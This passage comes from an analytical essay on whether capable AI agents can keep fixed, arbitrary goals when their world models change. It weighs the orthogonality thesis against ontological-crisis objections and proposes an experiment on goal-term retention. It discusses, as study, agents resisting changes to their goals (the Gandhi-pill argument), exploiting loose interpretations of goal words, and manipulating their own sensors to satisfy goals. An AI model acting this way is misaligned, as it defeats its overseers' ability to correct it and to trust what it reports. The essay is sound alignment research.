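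Waiting for a check helps only if the experts have something to find out. If the model discovers relativity before they do, and Field is right about "mass", no expert can discover which quantity the old word meant. The community has to choose, but it can't choose between two quantities it has never heard of. The model would have to teach people the new physics before asking them what they want, and would face the visitor's problem with the altruist. How it explained the options could also influence which one they chose.

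### A missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how a model treats a goal term after its beliefs about the kind have changed. To test this, researchers would have to change those beliefs by further training, keep the wording of the goal the same, and measure what the model does.

For example, researchers could give a model that plans menus the standing goal "serve no fish", without a reason. One copy would then train on invented documents reporting a discovery that eels had never been fish. Another would train on documents reporting that an authority had redefined "fish" to exclude eels, without any new discovery about the animals. A third would train on unrelated documents, to show the effect of the extra training itself. If the third copy still refuses to serve eel, the other two could behave in several ways.

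| After the "discovery" | After the "new definition" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| serves eel | refuses eel | The model keeps the word's old referent and updates its beliefs about it. |
| serves eel | serves eel | The model follows the community's current usage. |
| refuses eel | refuses eel | The choice depends on something that the training did not change. |

The researchers would also need to ask each copy whether eels are fish. If the first copy answered "no" but still refused to serve them, its stated belief would have changed while the representation that guides its choices stayed the same.

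## Do changes of theory rule out fixed, arbitrary goals?

Some writers argue that an agent able to replace its whole picture of the world could not keep any goal fixed. By contrast, using invented documents to convince a model that eels are not fish would change only a small part of its picture. If these writers are right, we can drop the common fear that an AI could be brilliant at science and strategy but use those abilities for something worthless, such as making paperclips.

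### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The fear depends on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any *final goal*, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be very skilled at these and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), training a very capable system therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

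Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to use, and argues that a highly intelligent agent could exist with nearly any other goal. He says that anyone who denies this for some goal is claiming that a rich society with a million years to build such an agent would fail. But he doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

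Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to the weak form, it follows that some possible agent makes paperclips without pay. The strong form adds that this agent needs no extra complexity or mental defect, and could be as good at making paperclips as we would be if we were paid.

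An agent could fit either description today and have a different goal next year. Defenders use a separate argument to show that it would keep its goal. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would expect taking it to lead to murders. A paperclip maker should likewise refuse to become something that makes fewer paperclips. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This objection is less convincing for an agent like the imagined machine of 1780, which scores every action with its current utility function. Rewriting its goal is also an action, and the machine would give it a low score while it still had the old goal.

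*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* asks how an agent would come to have a fixed goal. One reply is that unstable goals may become stable over time, because agents that steadily pursue the same thing have more influence on the future.

These arguments assume that the agent can still tell what its goal requires. Bostrom has only a footnote on cases where it can't. He writes there that an agent with a new ontology might restate its goal in the new terms, and he cites de Blanc. Armstrong also uses a footnote to set aside the problem of what connects a goal's symbols to the world.

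### The objection and its versions

The objection starts from what these footnotes leave out:

1. An agent's goal gets its meaning from the agent's world model.
2. A capable agent replaces its world model as it learns.
3. Nothing fixes how the goal translates from the old model into the new one.
4. So no capable agent has a fixed, arbitrary goal.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, begins with how people get through a change of worldview. On this account, a person has several selves with different priorities rather than a single utility function. The self making coffee in the morning cares about different things from the self walking around campus in the evening. When a discovery upsets the person's beliefs, each self works on it, and those that cope influence the others. The person survives the crisis with somewhat different values. Gillis argues that if minds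 can survive such a crisis only in this way, any mind capable of science must let its values drift. An AI that kept paperclips as its goal could then not do the pioneering science it would need to become overwhelmingly powerful, and people would notice it in time to stop it.

Gillis gave solving protein folding as one example of such science. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of most proteins in a standard test with close to experimental accuracy. It had a fixed training objective and no collection of selves to reconcile. AlphaFold only predicts structures and has no goals in the world, but it shows that a system can do some of this science without its values drifting.

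In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *obliqueness thesis*, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same values. It rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. One of her arguments is that utility functions are defined in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so intelligence and goals are correlated. Paperclips, for example, are a more natural thing to care about for a mind about as intelligent as ours than for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

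She adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry an old utility function over to a new ontology, and that the old function usually has to be distorted to fit. She would give up this argument if somebody found a satisfactory way, but she has others. One is that people who think longer about ethics tend to notice symmetries between cases and adjust their values to respect them.

Armstrong claims only that certain agents are possible, so Taylor's correlation would not contradict him. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the word "orthogonality", because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim.

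A series of posts on what it calls Axionic alignment makes the strongest claim. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025) accepts the thesis as a claim about abstract possibility but denies it for *reflective* agents, which interpret their own goals. On its account, an agent that understood why people had asked for paperclips would also understand when the request no longer applied. The post concludes that a reflective agent can't keep wanting something harmful, because harmful goals "dissolve under reinterpretation".

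*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), published three days later, gives the example of a goal to "cure cancer" set in 1950. The post says that cancer was then treated as a single disease, and that the meaning of "cure" also had to change once biologists found that "cancer" covers hundreds of distinct failures of genes and cells. This simplifies the history, since physicians in 1950 already distinguished leukaemia from breast cancer and treated them differently. It also exaggerates the discovery's effect on the goal. Curing hundreds of diseases takes longer than curing one, but a patient whose leukaemia has gone for good still counts as cured.

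Borderline cases are the main difficulty. In 2016 an international panel of pathologists renamed one kind of thyroid tumour to remove the word "carcinoma", because the tumour hardly ever spreads. An agent with the goal of reducing the number of cancers would have to decide whether the renaming counted as progress towards that goal.

Of the three versions, only *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* predicts that changes in an AI's values will have a harmless result. Gillis thinks values may drift toward some common attractor, such as keeping as many options open as possible, but admits that an AI might first drift to something "weirdly alien" and destroy us. Taylor expects values to change with intelligence but still differ between agents.

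*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more recent objection that doesn't rely on changes of ontology. It argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but we can't infer from it what a machine with a different origin would value.

### What the Axionic theorem proves

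The Axionic posts refer to a formal result. McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, a paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, distinguishes a goal's wording from the values an agent assigns to outcomes. The wording, G, is a finite string of symbols. The values come from an interpretation

I(G, M_w, M_s)

where M_w is the agent's model of the world and M_s is its model of itself. Two world models can predict equally well and still divide the world into different things and causes, so the same G can receive different values under each. Even if the agent's predictions settle down as it learns, its interpretation of G may not. McFadzean concludes that no amount of intelligence, learning or reflection guarantees a fixed goal.

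The theorem still leaves room for fixed goals. McFadzean says an agent can have one if it has something more than intelligence, such as an external anchor for its words or an ontology that it treats as privileged. Defenders of orthogonality could accept all of this, since they also hold that an agent's goal has to come from something other than its intelligence.

*Failure Theorems*, from the same series, dismisses hidden ontologies as "privileged anchoring in disguise". That objection is fair against someone who claims to derive a goal from intelligence alone, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who openly builds the anchor into the machine, for example by making it evaluate everything in its original ontology.

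### Does nothing fix the translation?

Few philosophical accounts of reference support the claim that nothing fixes the translation. On the strict description theory, the old definition and the facts fix it completely, although the term often turns out to refer to nothing. Lewis's repaired version needs a measure of nearness that neither the old theory nor the new one contains, so it gives the objectors more support. On the causal-historical theory, the original samples fix the referent whatever the agent later believes, unless the samples leave open which kind they stand for.

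Field's account gives the claim only limited support. No fact determines whether Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass, but many facts rule out volume and electric charge. Quine's and Putnam's arguments would make every translation arbitrary, but they apply equally to the old theory, so the goal would have been no better fixed before the agent learned anything.

On Kitcher's account, the engineers' reasons for each use of a term determine what it refers to in that use. Under causal descriptivism, the term has a fixed referent if the engineers attached enough description to it, but not too much. Iikawa and Sasaki's version favours the objectors most, because later speakers help to settle the referent and the agent may be one of them.

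The natural latents theorem limits McFadzean's argument because it guarantees that natural latents, though not necessarily other variables, carry over between models that divide the world differently. Colthurst (2013) also remarks that in practice, the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests a mapping between the old ontology and the new one.

We can still make the weaker claim that, for some goal terms, a change of theory leaves several translations open. Even settling what a term refers to wouldn't show what the agent will pursue, since its choices may depend on something else.

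### An uncertain goal can still rank most choices

A goal with several possible translations can still guide much of what an agent does. Suppose past use of "paperclip" doesn't settle whether plastic clips count, and a paperclip-making machine can choose among four plans.

| Plan | Steel clips | Plastic clips | Score if only steel counts | Score if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the iron ore and oil in the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
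| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| C | 800 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |

A beats B on both readings, while A and C are unranked relative to each other, like some of the options in the mass example. But all three beat leaving the ore in the ground, so the uncertainty about plastic would not help the residents of a town on top of the ore.

New physics also affects the concept of a paperclip less than the concept of mass. A paperclip has both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, but it is one paperclip whichever mass we mean, and the discovery of quarks didn't change how many paperclips there are. Taylor is right that a description of a paperclip in terms of particles would be very long, but the agent, like a particle physicist, can count paperclips without one.

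The agent's power raises questions about what "paperclip" means, even if physics never changes again. A clip a thousandth of the usual length needs only a billionth of the steel, so a machine that counted such clips as paperclips could make a billion times as many from the same supply. They would be too small to hold paper, and ordinary usage may not settle whether they are paperclips. The machine would have to decide, but more steel would be useful to it either way.

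### Reinterpretation need not lead to human values

The objection's conclusion combines two claims, that the agent's goal won't be fixed and that it won't be arbitrary. A goal can change repeatedly and still be arbitrary at every stage. To show that capable agents can't have arbitrary goals, the objectors need a reason to think different starting points lead to similar results.

Armstrong separates two ways orthogonality could fail. Under *incompleteness*, people could never build superintelligent agents with certain large classes of goals. Under *convergence*, all the superintelligent agents people built would end up with one of a few goals. He also asks why anyone who thinks AI systems will miss their intended goals should expect convergence, since accidents and faulty construction might instead scatter the goals more widely.

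De Blanc's method shows why translating goals doesn't by itself make them converge. The map between the two world models doesn't depend on the agent's goal, and the new utilities are averages of the old ones. So if the method turns one agent's utility function U into U′, it turns the opposite goal, −U, into −U′. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent that wanted to reach the right end and an agent that wanted to avoid it both keep those goals after discovering the fifth square.

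The two agents can end up with the same preferences only if U′ is constant, in which case neither has any preferences left. For example, an agent that wanted Mesmer's tub charged and one that wanted it uncharged would both become indifferent.

The same reasoning counts against the idea that harmful goals lose their meaning when an agent reinterprets its terms. "Cure this disease" and "spread this disease" depend on the same word. If a new theory of medicine leaves that word without a referent, the agent loses both goals; if the word still refers, it keeps both. To lose only the harmful goal, the agent would already have to interpret words in a way that favours human interests.

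*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* relies on the agent's understanding of why people gave it the goal. But an agent can understand a purpose without sharing it. For example, a tax lawyer may know what a legislature meant to achieve and still use a loophole in the law.

The post also says that interpretation aims at truth, so an agent would have to deceive itself to choose a reading just because it was easy to satisfy. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* undermines this by arguing that an agent can work out what will happen by predicting well, but not "what counts", and that it will exploit any freedom it has in interpreting its goal. If the facts leave the meaning of "paperclip" open, an agent can pick the reading that is easiest to satisfy without believing anything false.

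If some goals can't survive in powerful agents, they may be the ones people care about most. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, and that human values seemed much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that fails. He has also raised the possibility that only goals about an agent's own sensory data stay stable. A change of physical theory doesn't threaten such goals, but de Blanc rejected them because a machine can meet them by manipulating its sensory data, for example by propping up the pan of its balance.

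### Choosing a translation

The objectors have a better argument against the claim that an agent will protect its goal. Gandhi can refuse the pill because he knows what murder is and can predict that the pill would lead to more of it. Suppose the machine of 1780 has learned relativity and must decide whether to translate "mass" as rest mass or relativistic mass. It can't choose the translation that leads to the best results by its old utility function, because that function has no values for the new states, and the machine is still deciding which values to give them.

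Taylor makes a similar point about the proposal to choose the translation that warps the old goal least. The agent would first need a way to measure warping, and she thinks that choosing one measure over another is itself a value judgment.

This also weakens the argument from paid work to the strong form of orthogonality. If aliens paid us to keep the mass in a chamber low, there would be a fact about which quantity they were paying for, and we could discover it by trying both. An agent that wants low mass for its own sake has no one paying it, and if Field is right about the word "mass", there is no such fact for it to discover. It therefore faces a difficulty that the paid agent doesn't.

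The weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives, because an agent can have a built-in rule for reinterpreting its goal when its theory changes, such as "choose the quantity that is the same for every observer", and that rule may be as arbitrary as the goal. This is a bigger problem for engineers than for the thesis, because the machine's later behaviour may depend on a rule that nobody thought of as part of its goal.

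### Would the agent have to stop learning?

An agent that can't tell what it will value after a change of theory has a reason to avoid the change. Gillis thinks an agent protecting its goal must limit its own research, which would leave it weaker than agents that let their values drift.

How much research a machine gives up depends on how likely a new theory is to make it misread its goal. Suppose it fills 100 jars a day and expects a new theory to let it fill 130, but with probability p it will then misread its goal and fill none. If it adopts the theory, it expects to fill 130(1 − p) jars a day. This is more than 100 as long as p is below about 23%, so the machine would accept a fairly large risk to its goal. A defender of Gillis could reply that the machine has no good way to estimate p, because it doesn't yet know what the new theory will be.

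The machine might also leave the research to another system. To defend orthogonality, Armstrong imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, connected to a less intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal. The agent asks the oracle what each action would lead to, then chooses the action that best serves its goal. Together they act as a superintelligent agent with that goal, although the part that holds the goal never has to learn the oracle's physics.

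This works easily for paperclips. The agent asks how many each plan would produce, and the oracle counts them. It works less well for Mesmer's fluid, because the fluid doesn't exist and so no action will charge a tub with it. If the agent asks which of two bodies has less mass, the oracle has to ask which quantity the agent means, and the agent can't answer without learning some relativity.
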